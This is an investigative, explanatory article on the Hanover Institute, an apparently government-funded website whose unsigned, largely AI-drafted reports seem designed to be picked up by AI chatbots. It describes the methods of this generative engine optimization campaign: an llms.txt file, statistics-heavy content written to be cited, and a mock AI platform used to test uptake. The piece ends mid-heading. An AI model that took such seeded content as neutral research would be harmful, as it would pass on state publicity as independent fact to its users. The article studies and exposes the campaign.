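# The Hanover Institute's unsigned reports and its presentation as a think tank

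## What the Hanover Institute is and how it came to light

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a website that publishes unsigned research reports about Israel, the war in Gaza and antisemitism. The Guardian counted 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, published between 6 and 14 August 2026. Wullman (2026) relayed the count in *124 reports in nine days*, an article for the Israeli news site Ynet, and wrote that the reports average about 4,500 words and that 73 of them came out on 12 and 13 August. According to a notice at the foot of the page, Piro, Inc., a New York media company, distributes the material on behalf of Havas Media Germany, a Frankfurt advertising company, which acts for the Israel Government Advertising Agency (LaPam). LaPam buys advertising and publicity for Israeli ministries.

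A think tank is an organisation that studies public policy and publishes its findings to influence lawmakers, journalists and voters. American think tanks usually have an office, a board and named fellows whose reputations lend the work credibility. Many take money from companies or governments, so outside funding alone would not set Hanover apart. Hanover's website resembles a think tank's, with a methodology page, a page headed "Mission & Standards", a newsletter, and a menu that sorts the reports into seven topics and seven formats. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft that the site was "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank", citing its bland name, its layout and its red, white and blue colours (*Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*, 2026).

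### What a report looks like

Nearly every headline contains a question, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" or "Did Israel Expel Palestinians From Their Land?" A date, a one-sentence summary and, usually, a list of key findings appear below it. The body is divided into smaller questions, and the first sentence under each one answers it, generally with a number. The page also has bar charts, a note on methods and limits, frequently asked questions and a list of sources, but no author's name.

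The Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) is typical of the reports that drew attention. It opens by stating that no court has reached a verdict, and it reports zero trials and zero convictions.

Other reports have little to do with the war. *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) summarizes five academic papers on chatbots and image generators, four of them preprints. It is careful in places, for instance in separating what a chatbot does by default from what a determined user can force out of it, but its opening paragraph carelessly combines two different measures. According to that paragraph, attempts to draw biased content from six models succeeded "between 0% and 76%" of the time and averaged 75.7%. The six figures the report then lists are for antisemitic content alone and average about 51%, so the 75.7% must measure something else.

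A few reports present original research. For *We Measured the Same Antisemitic Conspiracy in Search and in the Feed* (2026), the institute searched Google for 14 questions about bankers and the Rothschilds and collected the top 123 results. Of these, 117 either debunked the conspiracy theory or gave a plain factual answer, and one affirmed it. In an online conspiracy community, 300 of 690 posts and comments affirmed the theory and 46 rejected it. In the methods note, the institute discloses that a language model sorted the material and acknowledges that the search terms skewed the community sample. Every search result that the model marked as affirming was checked manually.

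So the reports are more varied than Responsible Statecraft suggested when it described them all as being about Israel and Palestine. They are also repetitive. The Guardian, cited by Wullman, found that a single 2022 study of antisemitic comments on European news outlets' Facebook pages appears 454 times across 88 reports, or about five times per report.

### The law behind the footer

People could trace the website to Israel because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA). The act allows people in the United States to do publicity for a foreign government but requires them to register with the Justice Department and disclose the work. In written testimony, the watchdog group POGO (2017) explained that an agent must register within ten days, file its contract, and report every six months on its political activities and clients. The agent must also put a conspicuous identifying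 statement on anything it distributes to two or more people, which the law calls "informational materials," and get a copy to the department within 48 hours.

Under FARA, Piro is the registrant, and the foreign party it works for is the foreign principal. In the registration statement the department received on 2 June 2026, Piro (2026) named that principal as Havas Media Germany on behalf of LaPam and described its own services as strategic communications and media relations. The filings also contain page-by-page copies of the reports, stamped with the time of receipt. These copies are useful because a website's owner can change its pages at any time.

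### Why anyone would write for a chatbot

Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT on huge collections of text, much of it from the web. Many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer and cite the pages they find. A publisher can try to influence either the training text or the search results, a practice called generative engine optimization. Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* describes it as related to search engine optimization, the older practice of getting a page to the top of Google. A search engine lists links for the reader to choose from, but a chatbot often gives a single answer, so a page that contributes to it has far fewer competitors. Gizmodo noted that half of Americans use chatbots and a quarter use them every day.

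Israel had paid for this kind of work before. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) described nine websites created under a contract with Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Market Brew, a search-modelling company, simulated what chatbots were most likely to surface and wrote the content to match. The team then built a mock AI platform to test whether it would draw on the sites. One lesson was that AI platforms are most likely to pick up well-sourced information. Lee similarly told Responsible Statecraft that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, both of which the Hanover reports have.

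404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* pointed to more direct evidence, a file on the website named llms.txt, which is a plain-text page meant to help language models read a site. Piro also sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", which it advertises as a way to shape what chatbots tell people about a brand.

It seems safe to infer that chatbots were at least part of the site's intended audience, because someone who cared only about human readers would have little use for an llms.txt file. But the agreement that Piro filed does not give influencing AI as an aim, as Responsible Statecraft noted, and Lee thought the site might be meant for search-engine users as well as chatbot users.

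### From the filings to the headlines

Piro's contract was public for weeks before anyone wrote about the website. By 22 July, Responsible Statecraft had mentioned the contract in an article about another of Havas's American subcontractors, describing it as a $900,000 deal with the film producer Daniel Rosenberg, who co-founded Piro. A second work order, for $100,000 of "fact-based" content, is dated 20 July, and Piro reported it to the Justice Department on 29 July.

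The first reports came out on 6 August, according to both The Guardian and Responsible Statecraft. The next evening Piro filed a batch of them, some with timestamps only seconds apart.

The start date is somewhat less certain than the coverage suggests. The report on racial bias is dated 25 June and marked "updated August 6, 2026". The one on the banker conspiracy is dated 26 June, with the same update. A report comparing ChatGPT with Reddit, also from the Hanover Institute (2026), is dated 7 July, while *What Does the Documentary Record Show About Civilian Harm in Gaza?* (2026) is dated only 6 August. The institute may have had a smaller website up in June and revised its pages for an August launch, or the writers may have dated each text when they finished it and posted everything together. The 48-hour rule somewhat favours the second explanation, because if Piro had been distributing these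 reports for LaPam in June, it should have filed them in June. But agents do sometimes file late, and the dates on the reports don't show which explanation is right. The filings do establish that Piro was distributing the reports for LaPam by 7 August.

Politico broke the story on Friday 14 August in a newsletter item titled "Israeli PR wants to answer your ChatGPT questions". Its opening lines survive in *Incident 1659* (2026), part of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms attributed to AI. Politico connected the Justice Department filings with the website and found that ChatGPT was citing the site. Rosenberg told Politico that the work put "accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and countered misinformation about Israel. Calcalist (2026) in Israel, Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* in Britain and Politis' *Politico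 Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* in Cyprus all retold Politico's findings, so they don't independently confirm them.

By about 17 August, two outlets had added to Politico's reporting, which both credited. Responsible Statecraft counted at least 100 reports, brought in NewsGuard and ran a dozen articles through an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. It also reported that the footer describes Piro as the organisation's creator. But the footer in the filed copies describes Piro as distributing the material, with no mention of who created the material or the organisation.

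The Jerusalem Post (2026) re-examined the filings and gave the most careful account of them, including a list of questions they don't answer, such as who Hanover's researchers are. It also found that the website had released over 30 reports on each of 12 and 13 August. That finding is consistent with The Guardian's count of 73 for the two days and was published more than a week earlier, so the total does not depend on one newspaper's count alone.

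404 Media followed with its own report by 25 August. It covered the llms.txt file, ran its own detector test on three articles, and quoted at length from the institute's "about" page, including the claim that "accountability for the material is not anonymous". Gizmodo used that claim as its subheading a day or so later. 404 Media wrongly reported that Hanover is registered as a foreign agent. The registrant is Piro, and the difference matters to anyone trying to work out who is responsible for the website.

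The Guardian's investigation, published on 26 August, added the full count of reports and words and the finding that the institute does not appear to exist as a legal entity. It also reported that the website runs on a commercial platform that promises to get content cited by chatbots. Gizmodo, whose article of the same day relied on The Guardian and 404 Media, acknowledged that it could not independently confirm that AI had written the reports. Wullman's article for Ynet on 27 August largely summarizes The Guardian's, with attribution. It wrongly dates the website's registration to August, confusing Piro's registration in June with its filing of the reports two months later.

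These outlets quoted only one response from Piro or the institute, Rosenberg's answer to Politico. Neither Piro nor the institute replied to 404 Media, and the institute had not replied to Gizmodo by the time Gizmodo published its article.

### Whether the reports stopped

The Guardian's count ends on 14 August. About ten days later, 404 Media wrote that the institute was publishing "around a dozen articles" every few days, which suggests it was still active. That rate is far lower than in mid-August, when the website was releasing over 30 a day. 404 Media may have averaged a hundred-odd articles over the weeks since the launch, or it may have seen new ones appear.

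The US Department of Justice list of Piro's filings is uncertain support for 404 Media's account. It shows 21 sets of informational materials after 14 August: sixteen on 23 August, one on 26 August, two on 31 August, and one each on 2 and 4 September. The running numbers in the file names had reached only 38 by 14 August, while the website had 124 reports. The filed copies of the racial-bias and banker-conspiracy reports contain one report each. Unless other filings bundle several together, dozens of reports had still not been filed, and the sixteen sets from 23 August could easily be old ones. The five filed later look more like new work, but they could also be something other than institute reports, since Piro's registration also covers video and other content.

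The burst of publishing was over by mid-August, and it is unclear whether a few more reports followed. The website outlasted the press coverage. AIthropology Lab's *לייצר את המקור כדי לייצר את התשובה* (2026), a Hebrew-language essay of 2 September, still described the institute's funding page in the present tense. On 6 September, the newest entry on the Justice Department's list was Piro's filing of 4 September, numbered 60.

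## In what sense the institute does not exist

Responsible Statecraft wrote that the Hanover Institute is "not a real think tank", 404 Media called it "synthetic", and Gizmodo called it "opaque". These descriptions mean different things. Someone who calls an institute fake may mean that no company or charity of that name legally exists, that it has no office or staff, that it does no research, or that it only appears independent. One can be true without the others. Registration doesn't show that a charity has staff or does research, for example, and three people can do good research without it.

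### The search for a legal entity

The claim that the institute does not legally exist comes from The Guardian, and other outlets repeated it with less caution. In Ynet's English edition, Wullman wrote of "a purported U.S. research institute with no apparent legal existence" and attributed the finding to The Guardian. Wullman's Hebrew version, which Ynet had published about three and a half hours earlier, was blunter. Its headline uses "fictitious institute" (מכון פיקטיבי), and its summary describes an American "research institute" that does not exist, without the qualifier "apparent". It credits investigations in the US and Britain. The English headline also uses "fake think tank", so the English version is cautious only in its text.

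Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, made stronger claims in its headline and summary than in the body of its article. The headline, *İsrail finansmanlı, ABD merkezli sahte düşünce kuruluşu*, means "Israeli-funded, US-based fake think tank", and the summary refers to a think tank that does not exist. The body reports only that the website does not appear to have legal personality in any jurisdiction. The stronger claims don't seem to rest on any further search. The AI Incident Database was more careful. It used the word "purported" and added that reporters had found "no corresponding established think tank".

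According to Wullman, the Guardian's evidence is that it found no such entity in any jurisdiction, that the website gives no physical address, and that the terms of use are oddly vague about which law governs them.

Failing to find a registration does not prove that none exists. The United States has no national register of companies. Each state keeps its own, and a search finds only the names filed there. An organisation can call itself the Hanover Institute in public but be incorporated under another name. Some groups never file anything, because in many states a few people can create an unincorporated association just by agreeing to form one.

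A search can also turn up SourceWatch's *Hanover Institute*, which describes an unrelated New Hampshire nonprofit that campaigned over alumni affairs at Dartmouth College, in the town of Hanover. That nonprofit also shows how little incorporation proves. It had filed papers with the state and listed a president, secretary and directors, but its founder was its only employee, and its secretary testified in 2009 that the board had not met formally since at least 2004.

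Even so, The Guardian's finding is probably right, because Hanover may just be a name that Piro uses. A company can publish under a name that is not itself a company, as magazine publishers do with their titles, and remains legally responsible for what it publishes. States generally require a firm that does business under another name to register that name, though it is debatable whether running a free website counts as doing business. FARA requires the agent to register and label the material, which Piro has done, but it doesn't require the publication to be incorporated.

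The registration fits this explanation. FARA's definition of a "person" covers associations and organisations as well as companies, so a separate Hanover organisation working for LaPam would probably have had to register too, but only Piro appears as the registrant. This is still an inference. The footer identifies Piro as the distributor, so someone else could have set up the institute and given Piro the finished reports.

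According to Wullman, the institute's terms of use place the website under the laws of "the state in which the Institute is established" but never name the state. Think tanks normally name it. The terms of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, specify Michigan law and require anyone who sues to do so in Michigan within a year. The Manhattan Institute goes further and identifies its website's owner as the Manhattan Institute for Policy Research, Inc., "a New York Corporation".

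A governing-law clause settles in advance which law applies to a dispute. Hanover's works only for a reader who already knows where the institute was established, and if nobody established it anywhere, the clause selects no law. A court would then have to use its ordinary rules for choosing one. Someone may have copied a template and forgotten to complete it, or may have preferred not to name the state. The clause is written as though the institute exists, so it doesn't prove that there is no institute, but people who had recently incorporated one would have known which state to name.

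The copyright line at the foot of each page also names the institute. This is poor evidence that the institute is a legal entity, because US law allows a copyright notice to give a name by which the owner is generally known instead of the owner's legal name.

### Office and staff

The institute's website gives no address, names no employees or researchers, and leaves the reports unsigned. These omissions do not prove that the institute has no office or staff. On its "about" page, which 404 Media quoted, the institute refers to "the researchers" and defends its decision not to name them.

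Somebody must at least have chosen the topics, set up the website and arranged the searches behind the original studies. Those people could be Piro employees, freelancers or staff at another contractor. There could be very few of them. Publishing 73 reports in two days would conventionally take a large staff, but a small one could do it by leaving most of the writing to software.

The website shows no organisation around these people. The menus in the filed copies have links for "About", "Mission & Standards" and "Contact", but none for staff, fellows or a board. A reader can't tell who decides what to study, who checks a draft or who could order a correction.

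### Whether it does research

The word "fake" describes the institute's research less accurately. Most of the reports compile other people's publications, but several present original studies, and some of these describe their methods in detail.

For *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), the Hanover Institute searched YouTube from a US location using neutral queries such as "gaza explained". It removed duplicates, ranked the results by views and kept the top 40, of which 36 had English captions. Those 36 had 127.5 million views in total. A language model read the transcripts and flagged 72 places where a video stated a disputed claim as fact without attributing it to anyone. A stricter check removed 22 of these, leaving 50 claims in 19 videos. Thirty matched the Palestinian narrative, 19 the Israeli one, and one neither. The institute found exact wording in the transcripts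 for 44 of the 50 and, according to the methods note, someone read the results by hand.

Of the 555 sentences about violent acts in the same study, 206 named Israel alone as the actor and 198 named a Palestinian or Hamas actor alone. The balance was very different in the Hanover Institute's *How Gaza-War Headlines Name the Agent of Violence* (2026), which examined 1,976 news headlines. Only 19% depicted a violent act, and when one of those named an actor, it was Israel about 80% of the time. The institute sensibly explains that the headlines came from a period of sustained Israeli operations in Gaza, while the videos covered a century of wars and attacks by both sides. It also warns that neither count measures bias, since both depend on who was carrying out attacks.

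The research seems unlikely to be entirely made up. The study of the videos attributes its quotations to named channels, including Vox, Al Jazeera English and Ben Shapiro's, so anyone could expose an invented quotation by watching the video.

But the filed copy of the report leaves out parts of the method, although the institute calls its selection of videos "reproducible" and writes that the report "ships its full method". The copy gives only two sample queries and no search date more exact than 2026. It doesn't list all 36 videos, name the language model or include the full rules for coding a claim. The coding rules matter most, because the study depends on deciding which claims are "contested". The institute lists the questions it had in mind, such as whether Israel's conduct is apartheid and who started the conflict. But one of its examples, a sentence about the number of Palestinians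 killed in The Guardian's video, doesn't clearly belong under any of them.

The summaries can also overstate the methods. The Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) says in its subheading that the institute asked ChatGPT and Reddit "the same 20 Rothschild questions". ChatGPT did get 20, and it rejected the conspiracy theory every time. But according to the methods note, the institute ran only five short keyword versions through Reddit's search engine. It had planned ten but was limited by its data provider's availability.

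The main result may well hold despite this. Of 135 relevant Reddit posts, 56% affirmed the theory and 8% corrected it, even after the institute downgraded 12 of the 88 posts the model first marked as affirming. The admission about the missing searches is also mildly reassuring, since someone inventing a study would have little reason to invent a shortfall. But a language model can write a plausible paragraph of limitations about almost anything, so the admission shouldn't count for much.

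The Hanover Institute's *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* (2026) matched existing records for 20 American universities and concluded that only one of three commonly blamed factors, the protests of spring 2024, was correlated with the number of antisemitic incidents. Twenty universities is a small sample for separating three explanations that may well be related, since a large university is likely to have more protesters as well as more incidents.

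The institute, or whoever works under its name, did carry out some research, unless the method notes are false. It was desk research that one or two people could finish quickly with a language model and a service for collecting web data.

### The appearance of a think tank

Whether the website falsely appears independent depends partly on what a visitor would take it for. The institute's name resembles those of think tanks such as the Mackinac Center for Public Policy and the Manhattan Institute for Policy Research. The top menu lists "Research", "Methodology" and "About". Each report has topic tags and, after its list of sources, links to "related research".

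Even the institute's disclaimer is typical of think tanks. The footer states that "its reports take no policy positions", and the Manhattan Institute's *Research Integrity* and the Hudson Institute's *Institutional Integrity and Transparency* make similar declarations. Those two think tanks mean that the organisation has no official line and that its scholars reach their own conclusions. Hanover has no named scholars to whom a reader could attribute a conclusion, so its disclaimer presents the reports as having no point of view at all.

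Lee, the NewsGuard analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the website seemed designed to reach Americans curious about the conflict. Her phrase "a perfect mimicry" is fair for someone who arrives from a search engine and reads one page, though too strong for anyone who looks around and finds no experts. Responsible Statecraft supported its verdict, "not a real think tank", with the missing bylines and the disclaimer about Piro and the Israeli agency. The disclaimer is the better argument, because anonymous researchers could still be a think tank, but a website that an advertising agency's contractor runs for a government is closer to a publicity campaign.

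The "about" page describes only one person, an unnamed "original founder". In the passage 404 Media quoted, he was ten when he asked his grandmother's husband about the numbers tattooed on the man's arm and learned that he had survived Auschwitz. The story gives the institute a human origin and a moral purpose, although the website adds that it is "not offered as a credential". It may be true of someone involved, but nobody can check it without a name. The phrase "original founder" also suggests an organisation old enough to have changed hands, yet the institute's earliest reports are dated June 2026.

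As far as anyone has reported, Hanover did not invent any experts, unlike a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed the same month. *OpenAI חשפה* (Ginzburg, 2026) describes that operation's fictitious research institute, which posed as Israeli, published stolen articles and claimed links to Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Its website carried false statements about who was behind it. Hanover's website is laid out like a think tank's but names an Israeli government agency in the footer, so how misleading it is depends on whether visitors read to the bottom.

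### One report from top to bottom

The report on war crimes in Gaza illustrates the format. It opens with a summary and key findings, followed by eight sections. It is dated 10 August, and Piro's copy reached the Justice Department the next day.

The first section, on whether any court has convicted Israel, explains that the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant in November 2024 and that it cannot try them in their absence. The next two sections cover findings of war crimes by bodies other than courts, and match the alleged conduct to articles of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court. They are followed by an explanation of the three standards of proof a case must meet: one for a warrant, a higher one for confirming charges and the highest for a conviction. A graphic showing these in order looks like the bar charts elsewhere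 on the website but contains no data.

The report then gives Israel's figures for aid entering Gaza, in a table with a column for the body that published each number. It next covers the destruction of buildings and the dispute over the word "genocide". The question in the eighth section is whether "this framing" coincides with changes in attitudes toward Jews, and the section cites the 2022 Facebook study that appears all over the website. The conclusion ends with another question.

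The source list usefully labels each entry, for example as "Advocacy organization" or "Official record, self-reported by a party to the conflict". It labels two academic papers "abstract-sourced", an unusually frank admission that the report's details about them come only from their abstracts. Responsible Statecraft mentioned footnotes, but the filed copy gives names and years in the text and the full list at the end. 404 Media observed that the reports cite real sources without linking to them.

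The list of 13 sources also omits the most important documents. The report relies on a UN commission of inquiry, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International for its account of who has found war crimes, and on the International Criminal Court's decision for its account of the warrants, but it lists none of the four. Five of the listed sources come from Israeli government bodies.

The text also contains a mistake. The report lists Amnesty among the bodies that have formally found war crimes, but the two Amnesty statements it then describes are a call for an investigation and a conclusion about genocide. An editor checking the citations should have caught both problems, and a reader who sees labels, charts and a methods note might reasonably assume that someone had checked them.

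### What other think tanks disclose

The Hudson Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, publishes its street address, telephone number, audited accounts and Form 990, the annual return in which a tax-exempt American organisation lists its income, officers and directors. With rare exceptions, it also names its donors and how much they gave. The Manhattan Institute publishes its Form 990 too, but keeps its donors' names private.

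In both cases an outsider can identify a legal entity and the people who govern it, but Hanover's readers can't identify either. They do learn from the footer which government the material is for. That is more than the Manhattan Institute's readers learn about its donors, but FARA requires this disclosure, and no comparable law requires Manhattan to name its donors publicly.

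## Why the reports are unsigned, and who or what wrote them

On its "about" page, which 404 Media quoted, the institute says it leaves out its researchers' names because this is "the convention at institutional publishers", because a finding "should stand or fall on its sources", whoever assembled it, and because the subject attracts harassment. The Jerusalem Post reported another reason from the website, that the researchers all work to a common institutional standard.

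These reasons are independent, so if one is weak, the others can still hold. They also justify hiding different things. Fear of harassment, for example, is a reason to hide people's names, but hardly a reason to hide how many people there are or what they know about the subject.

### Bylines and house standards

The claim about convention is partly true. The Economist has published most of its articles without bylines since the nineteenth century because it considers its voice collective and believes that what is written matters more than who wrote it. Amnesty International and many UN agencies, whose work Hanover cites, often issue reports under the organisation's name alone.

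But these publishers usually name someone who worked on the publication. The Economist names its editor and signs its longer special reports. Human Rights Watch puts only its own name on a report's cover but generally credits the researchers and editors in the acknowledgments.

American think tanks, which the website resembles, mostly use bylines. On 7 August, the day Piro filed its first batch of reports, the Hoover Institution's *Iran Is Still Losing, Badly* (2026), a daily digest of its scholars' work, credited Victor Davis Hanson, Arvind Krishnamurthy and Orin Kerr in its opening paragraph. The American Enterprise Institute keeps a public directory of its scholars, sorted by policy area, with profile pages such as *M. Anthony Mills*. Hanover therefore combines a think tank's appearance with a magazine's rule against bylines, which isn't wrong in itself but is unusual for a think tank.

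There is good evidence that the reports follow a common standard. By The Guardian's count, relayed by Wullman, 55 of them attribute casualty or aid figures to "a party to the events", a phrase they use for both Israeli and Palestinian figures. The conclusions of the Hanover Institute's study of explainer videos and its study of news headlines also share a structure. Each opens with the words "So does", repeats the main figures, includes the claim that the pattern "does not stay" where the researchers found it, and ends with speculation about an effect on the public that the data can't measure.

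A shared template makes it less important to know which researcher wrote which report, but it doesn't explain why nobody's name is attached to the template. Newspapers have style guides and still print bylines, and a publisher that wanted to protect its staff could still name one editor as responsible for the standard.

### Judging a finding by its sources

The idea that readers should judge the sources and ignore the author is partly right. If a report quotes a World Bank figure, anyone can look it up, and its accuracy doesn't depend on who copied it. Anonymous writing also has a respectable history. The legal essay *Anonymity and Authority* cites the Federalist Papers as a prime example of worthwhile writing that anonymity made possible. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published those essays under the name "Publius" to defend the US Constitution.

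The Institute for Free Speech, which campaigns against many disclosure laws, takes the argument further in *Disclosure and Deliberation*. The paper is about whether organisations that urge citizens to lobby lawmakers should have to identify themselves. It argues that disclosure makes it easy for people to reject an argument without considering it. Some readers surely do dismiss anything that Israel paid for, including some correct figures.

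However, a reader of the Federalist Papers can assess the whole argument from the text alone. Readers of a data report have to trust the writer more, because they can't see which sources the writer left out. They also can't tell whether a source supports the sentence it is attached to unless they open it, so they can't judge the report by its sources without doing that.

The Hanover Institute makes its sources harder to check than necessary by not linking to them. This is only a nuisance when the source is an academic paper. For both preprints it cites, the study of headlines gives the authors, full title and catalogue number, so a reader could find either in a minute. The lack of links is still strange for a publisher that wants its reports judged entirely by their sources.

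The argument fails for the institute's original studies, because checking the source of a finding leads the reader back to the people who produced it. The source list for the study of explainer videos has only two entries, the study itself and YouTube, described as "public video search results and English captions". For its comparison of ChatGPT and Reddit, the Hanover Institute cites "Institute coding", where coding means sorting each item into a category according to written rules. For its search results on banker conspiracies, the Hanover Institute (2026) cites a "first-party" study of its own.

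### What a reader can check in the explainer study

The institute reported that 19 of the 36 most-watched explainers about Israel and Gaza state a contested claim as fact. To reach that count, it had an unnamed language model read every transcript, and the model flagged 72 statements. A stricter check removed statements that nobody disputes and those that the video had attributed to someone, hedged or balanced with the other side's view, leaving 50. The institute searched the transcripts for the exact wording of each remaining statement and found it for 44.

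Searching for exact wording is mechanical. It doesn't matter who does it, and readers can partly repeat it. The institute printed twelve quotations in two tables, six for each side's narrative, with the YouTube channel named beside each. It gave no video titles or timestamps, so a reader would have to guess which of Vox's videos to watch, but a patient person could probably confirm all twelve. Most of the remaining quotations do not appear in the filed copy.

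The coding, by contrast, requires judgement at every step. Someone or something had to decide that Vox's phrase "a violent extremist group dedicated to Israel's destruction" is a verdict on Hamas, that the verdict is contested, and that it belongs to the Israeli narrative. People who know the conflict well would disagree about these decisions, often along political lines. So it would help to know whether the coders were historians, students, publicists or the same language model checking its own work. The institute says that every flagged statement was "independently verified" but doesn't say by whom. It adds that someone read the results by hand, but doesn't give the number of readers or their qualifications.

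The stricter check could remove statements that the model had wrongly flagged, but the institute describes no comparable search for statements that the model had missed. The true number of videos with a contested claim could therefore be higher or lower than 19.

The institute's main result is inconsistent with its own counting rule. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the institute explains that it counted a statement only if it "could be matched to a verbatim quote". Six of the 50 have no such match, so by that rule the total should be 44. The Palestinian narrative would still have more statements than the Israeli one. The institute assigned 30 to the Palestinian narrative and 19 to the Israeli one, so even if all six came from the Palestinian group, the count would be 24 to 19.

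The claim that "more than half" of the videos reach a verdict is much more fragile. Nineteen of 36 is 53%. If one of those 19 was counted solely because of an unmatched statement, the share drops to exactly half, and if six were, it drops to 36%. The filed copy doesn't show which videos the six unmatched statements came from. A smaller discrepancy is that a chart caption gives the number of transcripts analysed as 35, not 36. A named author could probably clear up both points in a short email.

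### What a reader can check in the headline study

The study of headlines is easier to check. The institute took 1,976 headlines about the Gaza war, published by 11 news outlets between October 2023 and March 2025, and had a language model assign each headline one of six labels. Five of the labels record whom the headline names as carrying out a violent act: Israel, Hamas or other Palestinian militants, another armed group or state, both sides, or nobody. The sixth is for headlines that don't depict violence. The model had to go by grammar alone, so "In Gaza, Authorities Lose Count of the Dead", from The Wall Street Journal, counts as naming nobody, even though the cause of the deaths may be obvious to a reader.

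The sources-first argument works quite well here. An interactive chart on the website lets visitors point at any headline and see its text and label. If the chart is as complete as described in its caption, a sceptic could recode the entire collection in a few days without learning who coded it first. The printed numbers also add up. Of the 381 violent headlines, the model found 233 naming Israel, 30 naming Hamas or Palestinian militants, 18 naming another party and 11 naming both sides, which makes 292. The other 89 named nobody.

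It works less well for the selection of headlines. The institute used about 180 from each outlet over 18 months, or about ten a month, and a large news organisation published far more than that about this war. The institute doesn't explain how it chose its headlines.

The reliability test is harder to interpret. The institute had a sample of 401 headlines coded a second time, and the two codings agreed on 90% of them. It reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.855. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

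κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. With 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.855, chance would have produced agreement on about 31% of the headlines. Researchers usually regard a kappa above 0.8 as very good.

But the meaning of the figure depends on whether the second coder was a person or a model. If a person used the rules to label 401 headlines, a kappa of 0.855 is strong evidence that the model's labels are sensible. If the institute ran the same model again, the figure mostly shows that the model is consistent, and it could have made the same mistakes both times. The institute refers to "the two passes" and elsewhere uses "pass" for a run of a language model, so a second run seems more likely. A chart caption credits an "Opus codebook pass". That is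 probably Claude Opus, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, though the methods note mentions only "a frontier model".

To settle this, readers would only need to know whether the second coder was a person or a program, and if a program, which one. The institute could have said so briefly without naming anyone or exposing anyone to harassment.

The text also has mistakes that an attentive author would normally catch. According to the line under the title, when a headline names an actor, "it is Israel 80% of the time and no one 23%", but a headline that names an actor can't also name no one. The writer, or the software, combined a percentage of the 292 headlines that name somebody (80%) with a percentage of all 381 violent headlines (23%), of which 61% name Israel. The institute also describes Israel as the "majority" of named actors at every outlet, although its own figure for the lowest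 outlet is 50%.

### Harassment

The risk of harassment is the institute's best reason for anonymity. People who write or speak publicly about Israel and the Palestinians get threatened, whichever side they take. Canary Mission, an anonymously run website, publishes profiles of students and academics whom it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. In a federal trial in Boston in July 2025, an immigration official testified that many, perhaps most, of the names his team had examined in connection with campus protests came from that site. In October 2023, a truck with electronic billboards drove around Harvard displaying the names and faces of students whose groups had signed a statement blaming Israel for the Hamas attack.

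Jewish writers have had similar experiences. In Australia in early 2024, pro-Palestinian activists circulated the names and professions of hundreds of members of a private WhatsApp group for Jewish writers, artists and academics. Some members reported threats, and parliament later made it a crime to publish personal details maliciously. Somebody who writes on behalf of Israel's government about accusations of genocide could reasonably expect serious harassment.

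Still, publishers can protect authors while telling readers more than Hanover does. The philosophers Jeff McMahan, Francesca Minerva and Peter Singer founded the Journal of Controversial Ideas partly for authors who fear for their jobs or safety, and it lets them publish under pseudonyms. The editors use their own names and put submissions through peer review, so readers know who approved an article even when they don't know who wrote it.

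Hanover could do something similar. Readers could tell from consistent pseudonyms whether two people or twenty wrote the reports, and whether the same person keeps making the same kind of mistake. The institute could state that a researcher has a doctorate in statistics or reads Arabic. It could also ask an outside scholar to examine the coding and sign a short assessment. Piro's filings already identify the company's owners, so anonymity protects only the people working under them. Pseudonyms would protect those people nearly as well.

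### What the detectors found

Two news outlets used AI-text detectors to check whether people had written the reports. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 randomly chosen reports through GPTZero, which flagged 11 as AI-written with "high confidence" and one with "moderate confidence". 404 Media ran three through another detector, Pangram, which classified all three as entirely AI-written except for their bibliographies. 404 Media also described the website's images as AI-generated, without explaining how it determined this. Gizmodo wrote that it could not independently confirm that AI had produced the content.

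In the filed copies of both studies, the institute discloses that a language model did the coding, but it does not say who or what drafted the text.

404 Media thought the answers often read like "word salad nonsense". Its example, from a report about starvation in Gaza, includes the sentence "The reframe is the denominator." The writer seems to have meant that six documents from five organisations, all reaching the same conclusion, are only a count of opinions, and that another organisation's agreement wouldn't turn them into a court ruling. The point is intelligible but the English is very odd, which is weak evidence of machine writing because people often write odd English too.

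### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model can estimate the probability of each word given the words before it. *LogLikelihood*, a basic method that *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) used for comparison, takes the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

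Here n is the number of words and wᵢ is the word in position i. Software tends to choose likely words, so a high average suggests that software wrote the text. But people also write predictably when they follow a formula, as lawyers and civil servants do.

GPTZero and Pangram work differently. Both are neural networks trained on examples. According to the same study, GPTZero's developers used large collections of human writing and of text from several language models. Pangram's developers matched human texts with closely similar machine-written ones. A network trained on human restaurant reviews and machine-written essays may learn to detect the subject, but if the texts match in subject and form, it has to learn differences in the writing.

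Pangram also splits a long document into segments and scores each one before reaching an overall verdict, as *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains. That is presumably how it could separate the body of a Hanover report from the bibliography. Its verdict on the bibliographies doesn't show that a person compiled them, because a bibliography consists mostly of titles that other people wrote and would look human even if a program had put it together.

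### How often they are wrong

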